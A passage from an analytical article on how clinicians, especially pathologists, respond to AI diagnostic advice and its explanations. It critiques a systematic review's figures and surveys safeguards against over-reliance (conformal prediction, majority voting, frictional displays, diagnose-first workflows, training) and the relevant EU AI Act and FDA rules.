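| Safety | Are they less likely to accept wrong advice? | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These are percentages of studies, so a study with a handful of clinicians counts as much as one with nearly a hundred. The meaning of "positive" also depends on the outcome. For understanding, it often means clinicians rated an explanation as clear, without any comparison. For preference, it means they had a favourite, which may not have helped them.

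The 68% for decision-making is the least reliable figure. The reviewers count Jin's experiment with neurosurgeons as a positive result, although the heatmap itself did not significantly improve accuracy. They also include the Augsburg questionnaire, which did not compare anyone's diagnoses.

Only six studies directly tested safety, too few for their percentages to mean much. Both positive results came from designs that encouraged doctors to weigh alternatives, one by showing similar past cases and the other by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis. By contrast, ten clinicians in a study by Bergomi's group followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had deliberately made it misclassify. The rate was the same for every type of explanation, although the clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases.

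The reviewers graded each study's risk of bias against five criteria suited to its design. Studies that met four or five criteria were rated low-risk, those that met three moderate, and those that met fewer high-risk. However many criteria they met, studies with fewer than ten clinicians were rated high-risk, and those with 10 to 19 could not be rated low-risk. In total, 31 studies were rated high-risk, 13 moderate and eight low-risk. These add up to 52, so the reviewers probably counted one study twice.

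Not all low-risk studies tested diagnosis. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps of chest X-rays highly for clarity and trust. In the largest low-risk study, 118 participants who were not medical experts trusted counterfactuals more than heatmaps.

In 21 of the 51 studies (41%), researchers did not measure behaviour. Eight of these relied on visual checks by one to three specialists, and 13 used questionnaires. A clinician can rate a heatmap in a minute, and the researcher does not need to know the correct diagnosis, whereas measuring behaviour takes a controlled experiment on cases with confirmed diagnoses. The 41% conflicts with the table, where the reviewers count 34 studies that measured decisions. If 21 studies measured no behaviour, at most 30 could have measured decisions.

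### Claims that go beyond the original studies

Ud Din and colleagues write in their review that clinicians overestimate how well they understand explanations. Their main source is *Translating the machine* by Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in which 27 clinicians assessed AI analyses of eye scans for complications of cancer drugs. The review calls these clinicians ophthalmologists, but seven were oncologists and ten were ophthalmic practitioners. The study's abstract focuses on trust and does not mention clinicians overestimating their understanding. When the AI was wrong in complex cases, explanations correctly lowered experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. It is plausible that clinicians overestimate their understanding, but this study is weak evidence for the review's claim that self-reports "systematically" exaggerate the benefit of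 explanations.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* by Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) reports 202 survey responses from 45 doctors who saw AI heatmaps on chest X-rays in an emergency department. In 41 responses (20%), the doctor said that the heatmap had contributed to a decision. Twelve of these mentioned the treatment plan, 11 mentioned further tests and six mentioned the final diagnosis. The review says that the doctors did not change their diagnoses and presents this as important real-world evidence to weigh against the experiments, but the study never compared diagnoses with and without the AI.

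Some doctors also reported ordering COVID-19 tests because of the AI, and some of these tests were positive. The heatmap showed the probability of pneumonia at each point, so it was the AI's result rather than an explanation of that result. Carlile and colleagues therefore provide no evidence that explanations leave diagnoses unchanged.

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) report that five gastroenterologists differed in the explanations they preferred. One preferred Grad-CAM heatmaps, one preferred a display based on named concepts, two chose combinations or said that it depended on the use, and one wanted no explanations. Another summary in the review overstates this result by saying that the five preferred concept-based explanations to ordinary heatmaps.

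### Why ratings and behaviour can differ

A clarity rating measures how easily a doctor could read an explanation, so a clear explanation would score just as high if it misrepresented the model. Doctors also tend to rate an explanation highly when it agrees with their own view, but the doctor and the AI can both be wrong in the same way. If both miss a small tumour and focus on a patch of inflammation, a heatmap centred on the inflammation will look convincing.

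In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, most doctors preferred the explanations that matched what they expected the model to look at. Some said they liked these explanations because the lesion was highlighted more accurately. But a doctor who rejects every explanation that misses the lesion may discard one that would have shown the model was relying on a shortcut.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar conflict in cancer staging. In interviews, radiologists placed the most trust in the explanation that followed familiar clinical reasoning. They found a more abstract display hard to interpret, and it lowered their confidence when it exposed errors in the AI's overall decision. A developer who chose explanations by trust ratings would drop the abstract display, though it could help radiologists catch mistakes.

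Agreement can also shorten the time doctors spend checking. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, professionals decided faster when the AI agreed with their initial decision, and faster still when it also gave an explanation. When the AI disagreed, an explanation made them think for longer. The cases with explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of the extra speed.

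Rezaeian and colleagues measured both trust and accuracy as 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the extra detail had no significant effect on trust but lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest AI display, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the drop in accuracy.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye tracking to record where 19 intensive care doctors looked as they made prescribing decisions in a simulation. Unsafe AI advice attracted more attention than safe advice, but the doctors did not look noticeably more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how long they looked at them. The task did not involve cancer, and a doctor can learn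 something from a brief glance, but a high usefulness rating evidently does not show what the doctor checked.

In pathology, too, doctors' stated reliance on AI differed from their observed reliance. In Meyer's experiment, participants' opinions of the tool did not predict their reliance on it. In Articulate Pro, few pathologists thought that the AI might reduce requests for stains, although requests had fallen.

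### The case for measuring acceptance

Acceptance still matters, because a tool that nobody uses cannot help patients. *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of theories about AI in pathology, argues that pathologists need to trust a tool before they will adopt it, and that they lose trust when its advice conflicts with their own observations. An explanation may preserve that trust by giving them a reason for the disagreement. On this view, explanations should not be dismissed because they fail to raise accuracy in a short experiment, where participants have to look at the AI's advice whether or not they trust it.

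But an explanation that increases use can also increase the harm from wrong advice. In an invented example, a tool prevents ten errors and causes four for every 1,000 cases in which doctors use it. If they use it in 300 cases, it prevents three errors and causes 1.2, a net gain of 1.8. Adding a heatmap increases use to 900 cases. If doctors check the advice as carefully as before, the net gain triples to 5.4. If they check less carefully and the tool causes eight errors per 1,000 cases, it prevents nine and causes 7.2, and the net gain is 1.8 again.

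Few studies have tested the theory directly. The Augsburg pathologists said that explanations made the AI more trustworthy, but the study did not track whether they went on to use it more. To test the theory, a hospital could give some pathologists a tool with explanations and others the same tool without them, then record how often each group used it and how many errors each made.

Questionnaires are most useful earlier in development. In Augsburg, the questionnaires and accompanying sessions showed that pathologists had trouble separating the AI's grade from its explanation. The heatmap marked the areas of highest interest in red, but pathologists were used to red meaning malignant tissue. A developer can fix that before running an expensive experiment.

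## Measures against over-trust and the rules that require them

Explanations are one way to keep doctors from accepting wrong AI advice. Software can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low, or require doctors to consider alternatives. Hospitals can have several doctors vote, have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or train them to expect errors. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards thoroughly with pathologists.

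| Safeguard | Who has tested it | Comparison with ordinary AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Software abstains when uncertain | Computer tests on slides, without readers | None with readers |
| Several doctors vote | Pathologists and trainees, with votes combined afterwards by computer | Yes |
| Screen shows similar cases or opposing explanations | Orthopaedists, spine surgeons and radiologists | One study, on chest X-rays |
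| Doctor records a diagnosis first | Pathologists in routine use; radiologists and primary care doctors in experiments | Only in the experiments |
| Training and warnings | Pathologists received them in several studies | None |

### Software that declines to answer

A team at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University designed TRUECAM, a framework that developers can add to an existing slide model, partly to stop the model from assigning one of its known diagnoses to unfamiliar tissue. The work appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. According to PolyU (2026), TRUECAM detects inputs outside the model's scope, removes highly ambiguous regions of the slide, and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to keep the error rate within a chosen limit. It prompts a pathologist to review the case when uncertainty is high or the input is out of scope.

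A check for unfamiliar tissue typically measures how far a slide's features lie from those in the training data. Removing ambiguous regions helps because they can dilute the evidence from the tumour. Scar tissue, for example, may look the same in two types of lung cancer, and a slide may contain hundreds of patches of it.

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses. In its simplest version, developers take *n* slides that have known diagnoses and played no part in training. For each slide, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. They then sort these numbers and choose a cut-off *q* that matches the error rate *α* they are willing to accept:

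$$
q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of }\{1-\hat p(\text{correct diagnosis})\},\qquad
C(x)=\{y: 1-\hat p(y\mid x)\le q\}
$$

The set *C*(*x*) contains every plausible diagnosis *y* for a new slide *x*. With 99 slides and an accepted error rate of 5%, *q* is the 95th smallest number. If that number is 0.70, the set includes every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 0.30. A slide with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 gets one diagnosis, while a slide with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both, and the software refers it to a pathologist.

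Over many slides, the set will leave out the correct diagnosis no more than 5% of the time. This guarantee covers all slides together, including those the software refers, so the error rate among its definite answers can be higher. Suppose the software reads 1,000 slides and lists both diagnoses for 300 of them. Those 300 sets cannot be wrong if the patient has one of the two cancers, so all 50 permitted errors could fall among the other 700 slides, giving the definite answers an error rate of 7.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new slides resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. A different scanner or an unfamiliar disease can break that assumption, so a separate check for out-of-scope inputs is sensible.

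*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* reports that an AI system reading prostate biopsies made 14 errors in cancer diagnosis without conformal prediction and one error in 794 predictions with it. The method abstained on 175 predictions (22%), flagging them as unreliable, so a pathologist would have had to review about 13 flags for each error avoided. That adds little work if a pathologist was going to read every biopsy anyway, but a lot for a laboratory that hoped to clear cases automatically.

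PolyU reports that models with TRUECAM consistently beat the same models without it on accuracy, robustness, interpretability, data efficiency and fairness. The team tested it on lung, breast, brain and kidney cancers and on a task with 46 classes. Accuracy gains from a system that can decline cases are hard to interpret without knowing what share it declined, because any model does better when its hardest slides are left out. The experiments were computational, so they cannot show whether the prompts would lead pathologists to look more carefully.

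Pathologists may not respond to a low confidence score. In the laryngeal biopsy experiment, all six carcinomas that the model missed had low confidence scores, but some pathologists still accepted the wrong diagnosis. If the software had withheld its diagnosis on those slides, they would have had no wrong answer to follow. Withholding low-confidence diagnoses might have lost little benefit, because the AI barely improved the pathologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis in those cases.

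### Several pathologists and a vote

Pathologists already consult colleagues about difficult cases. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, tested whether a majority vote would filter out errors that individual doctors had accepted from an AI. They recruited 18 pathologists, 10 residents and 4 medical students from 10 American medical centres. Participants looked for mitoses, or dividing cells, in 48 small images of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The number of mitoses helps determine the tumour's grade. Three doctors had identified 88 mitoses using an antibody stain that makes dividing cells easier to see.

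Participants first marked the mitoses without help. At least three months later, they examined the same images, now flipped or rotated, with boxes around the cells that an AI had detected. A computer formed each group by drawing an odd number of participants at random, and kept only the cells that more than half of them had marked. It repeated this 100 times for each group size. The participants never met to discuss the images.

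The researchers measured reliance with two ratios:

$$
\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected}}{\text{all cases with the doctor wrong and the AI right}}
$$

$$
\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct answers kept}}{\text{all cases with the doctor right and the AI wrong}}
$$

Both ratios should be close to 1. A doctor who always copied the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a doctor who always ignored it would score the reverse. One minus relative self-reliance is the rate of negative consultations among the cases where one was possible. For groups, the "doctor's answer" was the same group's majority vote without AI.

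In the table, precision is the share of marked cells that really were mitoses, and recall is the share of mitoses that were found.

| Measure | One reader with AI | Three readers with AI | Nine readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.878 | – |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 | 0.967 | – |
| Precision | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| Recall | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.841 |

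When the AI was wrong, single readers who had been right gave up the correct answer about 26% of the time, compared with less than 4% for groups of three. Accuracy improved less clearly, with a statistically significant gain in precision only for groups of five or more and no significant gain in recall for any group size shown here. Even groups of nine readers with AI were less precise than the AI alone.

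Voting works when most readers reject a given error. If each of three readers independently has a 10% chance of accepting a false mitosis, the majority will accept it only 2.8% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority will accept it 65% of the time, which is slightly worse than relying on one reader. Gu and colleagues found that most of the AI's false detections persuaded fewer than half the participants. Voting would not correct a more convincing mistake, such as a missed cancer that looks benign to nearly everyone.

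Some of the improvement may have little to do with AI. Voting also averages out readers' ordinary inconsistency, and these ratios count some of that inconsistency as over-reliance. The accuracy comparison did not include groups that voted without AI, so it cannot show how much voting alone would have achieved. The *p*-values for reliance should also be treated with caution. The computer formed its groups from at most 15 people with the same AI setting, so groups of nine share most of their members and are not independent tests.

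A participant took about 23 minutes to examine the 48 images with AI, so a group of three would need almost 70 minutes in total, plus any time spent on coordination. Gu and colleagues suggest small groups for cases in which the AI and the doctors are confident, and larger ones for doubtful cases. But a hospital that selected cases this way would not send a case to a larger group if the AI and the doctors were confident in the same wrong answer.

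The experiment also recorded how participants used the explanations, data that studies of routine practice lack. Each AI detection came with a card that participants could open to see a GradCAM++ heatmap, confidence scores, similar examples and other evidence. Of the 29 participants who used the AI, 14 never opened a card. On average, participants opened cards for 15% of detections and looked at each card for about four seconds.

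In breast screening, an AI could also replace the first of two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists reviewed a first opinion that came sometimes from an AI and sometimes from a colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This is evidence against automatic deference, but the arrangement was not better overall. At the cancer rate of ordinary screening, radiologists would have recalled an estimated 20.8% of women with the AI as first reader and 16.8% with a human, partly because the AI raised more false alarms.

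### Screens that make doctors compare

An AI could also support a doctor without recommending a diagnosis. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, call this "frictional AI" because it deliberately leaves the doctor with some work. They tested it with ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six residents, who looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. Each doctor first recorded a diagnosis. The system then showed the two most similar past cases with that diagnosis and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. It never classified the X-ray, and the doctor could change the diagnosis after seeing these cases.

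Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% over 288 decisions, which was not significant (*p* = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 answers, 11 for the better and five for the worse. The published test treats the first and final answers as unrelated samples, but the design requires a paired test. That gives a *p*-value of about 0.21, so the result could still easily be due to chance.

Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the residents did, yet the residents rated the examples as more useful than the specialists did. The residents had started with higher accuracy (83% against 76%), so they had slightly less room to improve. But this is another case where doctors' ratings did not match the effect on their diagnoses.

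In the "judicial" version, the system presents evidence for both sides. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) had 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnose 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with two heatmaps, one marking the evidence for a fracture and the other the evidence against it. A doctor who sees only the first map might take it as confirmation, whereas a doctor who sees both has to decide which is more convincing.

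Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (*p* = 0.045), with a reported accuracy increase of 0.24. Less experienced doctors benefited less, possibly because comparing two maps takes more mental effort. The *p*-value is only just below 0.05 and applies to one combination of experience and difficulty. With several combinations to examine, one could reach that level by chance.

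These two studies are the only positive safety results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, who describe the frictional system's effect on accuracy as significant, although it was not significant. Both studies compared doctors' final answers with their own first answers, so neither can show whether doctors would have made more mistakes with an ordinary AI recommendation, which is what matters for over-reliance. A system that gives no diagnosis can't lead a doctor to copy a wrong one, but doctors also lose much of the benefit when the AI is right.

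A related design keeps the AI's suggestion but makes the doctor verify it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes a system that retrieves images with a given label and leaves the clinician to judge whether they match the patient's. A poor match gives the clinician a reason to doubt the label. The design improved clinicians' accuracy on chest X-rays compared with earlier kinds of explanation, especially among radiologists who were unsure of their decision. The method would suit pathology slides, since pathologists also learn from reference images, but no comparable experiment has tested it on them.

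### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI

One safeguard is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. This is meant to prevent anchoring, but doctors can still defer to the AI afterward. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they made an initial reading before seeing it as when they saw the advice first.

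*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the order directly in a larger experiment. It randomly assigned 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs each, either before or after seeing AI suggestions. Doctors who saw the suggestions first later reconsidered their answers with the suggestions hidden, so both groups answered twice. Final accuracy was about the same, differing by two percentage points (confidence interval −9.1 to 5.0).

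Xu and colleagues still recommend having doctors decide first, because seeing the AI's output first usually increased the share of "deferential" doctors, their term for those who were right only when the AI was right. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among doctors who also read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded.

The label is a poor measure of deference in this experiment because the task was so hard. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, about 78% of doctors would misdiagnose both of any two photographs on their own, and most doctors saw only two or three on which the AI was wrong. Many would therefore have looked deferential even if the AI had not influenced them. It is also not very reassuring that wrong advice barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, because their accuracy was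 already so low.

The experiment provides rare evidence on written explanations. In a separate task, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it included a written explanation, compared with 8.6 points when it gave only a prediction and confidence score. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 points without it. The primary care doctors did not show this pattern. Their accuracy rose least with the written explanations, although the difference from the prediction and confidence score alone was not significant.

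Among pathologists, the best evidence comes from the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, although that study did not randomly compare this order with concurrent reading. The drawbacks it revealed were the extra work and the temptation to leave a doubtful area for the AI to check. In Gu's experiment, eight of the 29 AI users adopted a version of the method unprompted, keeping the boxes hidden most of the time and switching them on briefly for each image.

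Even if locking a first diagnosis changes nobody's behaviour, it also records what the pathologist thought before seeing the AI's output, which concurrent reading does not. If follow-up later reveals a missed cancer, the hospital can use this record to check whether the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis after seeing the output.

### Training and warnings

Hospitals usually begin with training because it is cheap and requires no software changes. In the laryngeal experiment by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, pathologists received a videoconference tutorial and a written user guide, yet some of them accepted wrong predictions marked as low-confidence. The researchers recommend teaching pathologists to use confidence scores, but their results suggest that a short introduction may not be enough. The training's effect is unknown because all the pathologists received it.

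Warnings may not be enough to prevent over-trust. Gu's team displayed a highlighted message throughout the AI-assisted stage, reminding participants to rely on their own judgement. Participants who had been right still switched to the AI's wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The message may have made these switches less frequent, but it did not eliminate them.

*When AI Becomes the First Consultant* proposes a more demanding approach for medical students and trainees. They would interpret the case, list possible diagnoses and weigh the evidence before consulting an AI, then use it to challenge their reasoning. The paper describes this as a conceptual model that has not been validated experimentally.

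Practice on the software's known failures seems more promising than general advice. A laboratory could have pathologists diagnose slides on which its own software had failed, such as carcinomas in tissue cut at a misleading angle, and tell them the correct diagnosis after each attempt. A randomised comparison with the usual tutorial would have to test pathologists on new slides of the same kind. It would also have to include enough correct AI advice to show whether the training had merely made them distrust the tool.

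### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a medical device as high-risk if its AI needs an independent check before sale. This covers most software that helps diagnose cancer from slides. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

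Article 13 of the Act requires the developer to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not prescribe a heatmap or any other particular kind of explanation.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an AI system contributes to certain decisions that significantly affect them. But it applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and most diagnostic devices are high-risk by the other route. The explanation is also meant for the person affected, so it would not necessarily help a pathologist detect a mistake.

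Under the original text of the AI Act, the high-risk duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. With either date, pathologists will have used AI in routine work for years before Article 14 covers it.

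Under existing device law, manufacturers of diagnostic tests must reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible, taking account of users' knowledge and training, and must provide evidence of their tests' performance. A regulator could treat over-reliance as an error in use and ask for evidence that the design limits it.

### What the US regulator requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate in 2021 and created a category for software that assists pathologists in reading digital slides. Labelling must present such software as an aid for use alongside the complete standard evaluation of the slide. Paige Prostate's authorised use is more specific and places the software after the pathologist's initial review. This is a form of second read, though the authorisation does not require the pathologist to record the first diagnosis. The concurrent reading in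 the later phase of Articulate Pro would not fit Paige Prostate's authorised use.

The FDA also requires developers in this category to test intended users with and without the software. In Paige's study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, and the software improved their detection of cancer by 7.3% on average without affecting their reading of benign slides. This kind of test measures how well pathologists perform with the software, which is more informative than the accuracy of the software alone. However, an average across all slides can hide a drop in pathologists' accuracy on the slides the software gets wrong.

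Separate rules govern decision-support software, and the FDA revised its guidance on them in January 2026. American law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, but only if it lets them independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a model that analyses tissue slides remains a regulated device however good its explanations are. A tool that uses only a patient's records may qualify if it meets the other conditions.

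For those exempt tools, the explanation takes the place of regulatory review, so it matters more whether the explanation works. The I3LUNG experiment is concerning because specialists followed most of the tool's wrong suggestions about disease control even though it showed SHAP charts.

### Informing users and showing that it works

A developer could meet a duty to inform by describing automation bias in the manual, displaying a confidence score and reporting the model's error rate. Showing that this information works would require evidence that users who receive it reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Article 14 mainly imposes a duty to inform. It requires a design that enables people to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not specify an experiment to show that they resist it. The American exemption for decision support likewise requires that doctors be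 able to review the basis of a recommendation, but not that they actually review it.

The FDA's requirement for pathology software comes closer to the second kind because it calls for a study of users, but that study tests the software as a whole. If an explanation has no effect, or makes pathologists more likely to accept errors, the software can still pass if its correct advice helps enough.

Regulators could close much of this gap by asking developers to report users' accuracy separately for when the software was right and when it was wrong. A study that records each pathologist's diagnosis with and without the software already contains the necessary data, although the developer might have to add slides on which the software fails. Testing the effect of the explanation would also require a group that uses the software without it.
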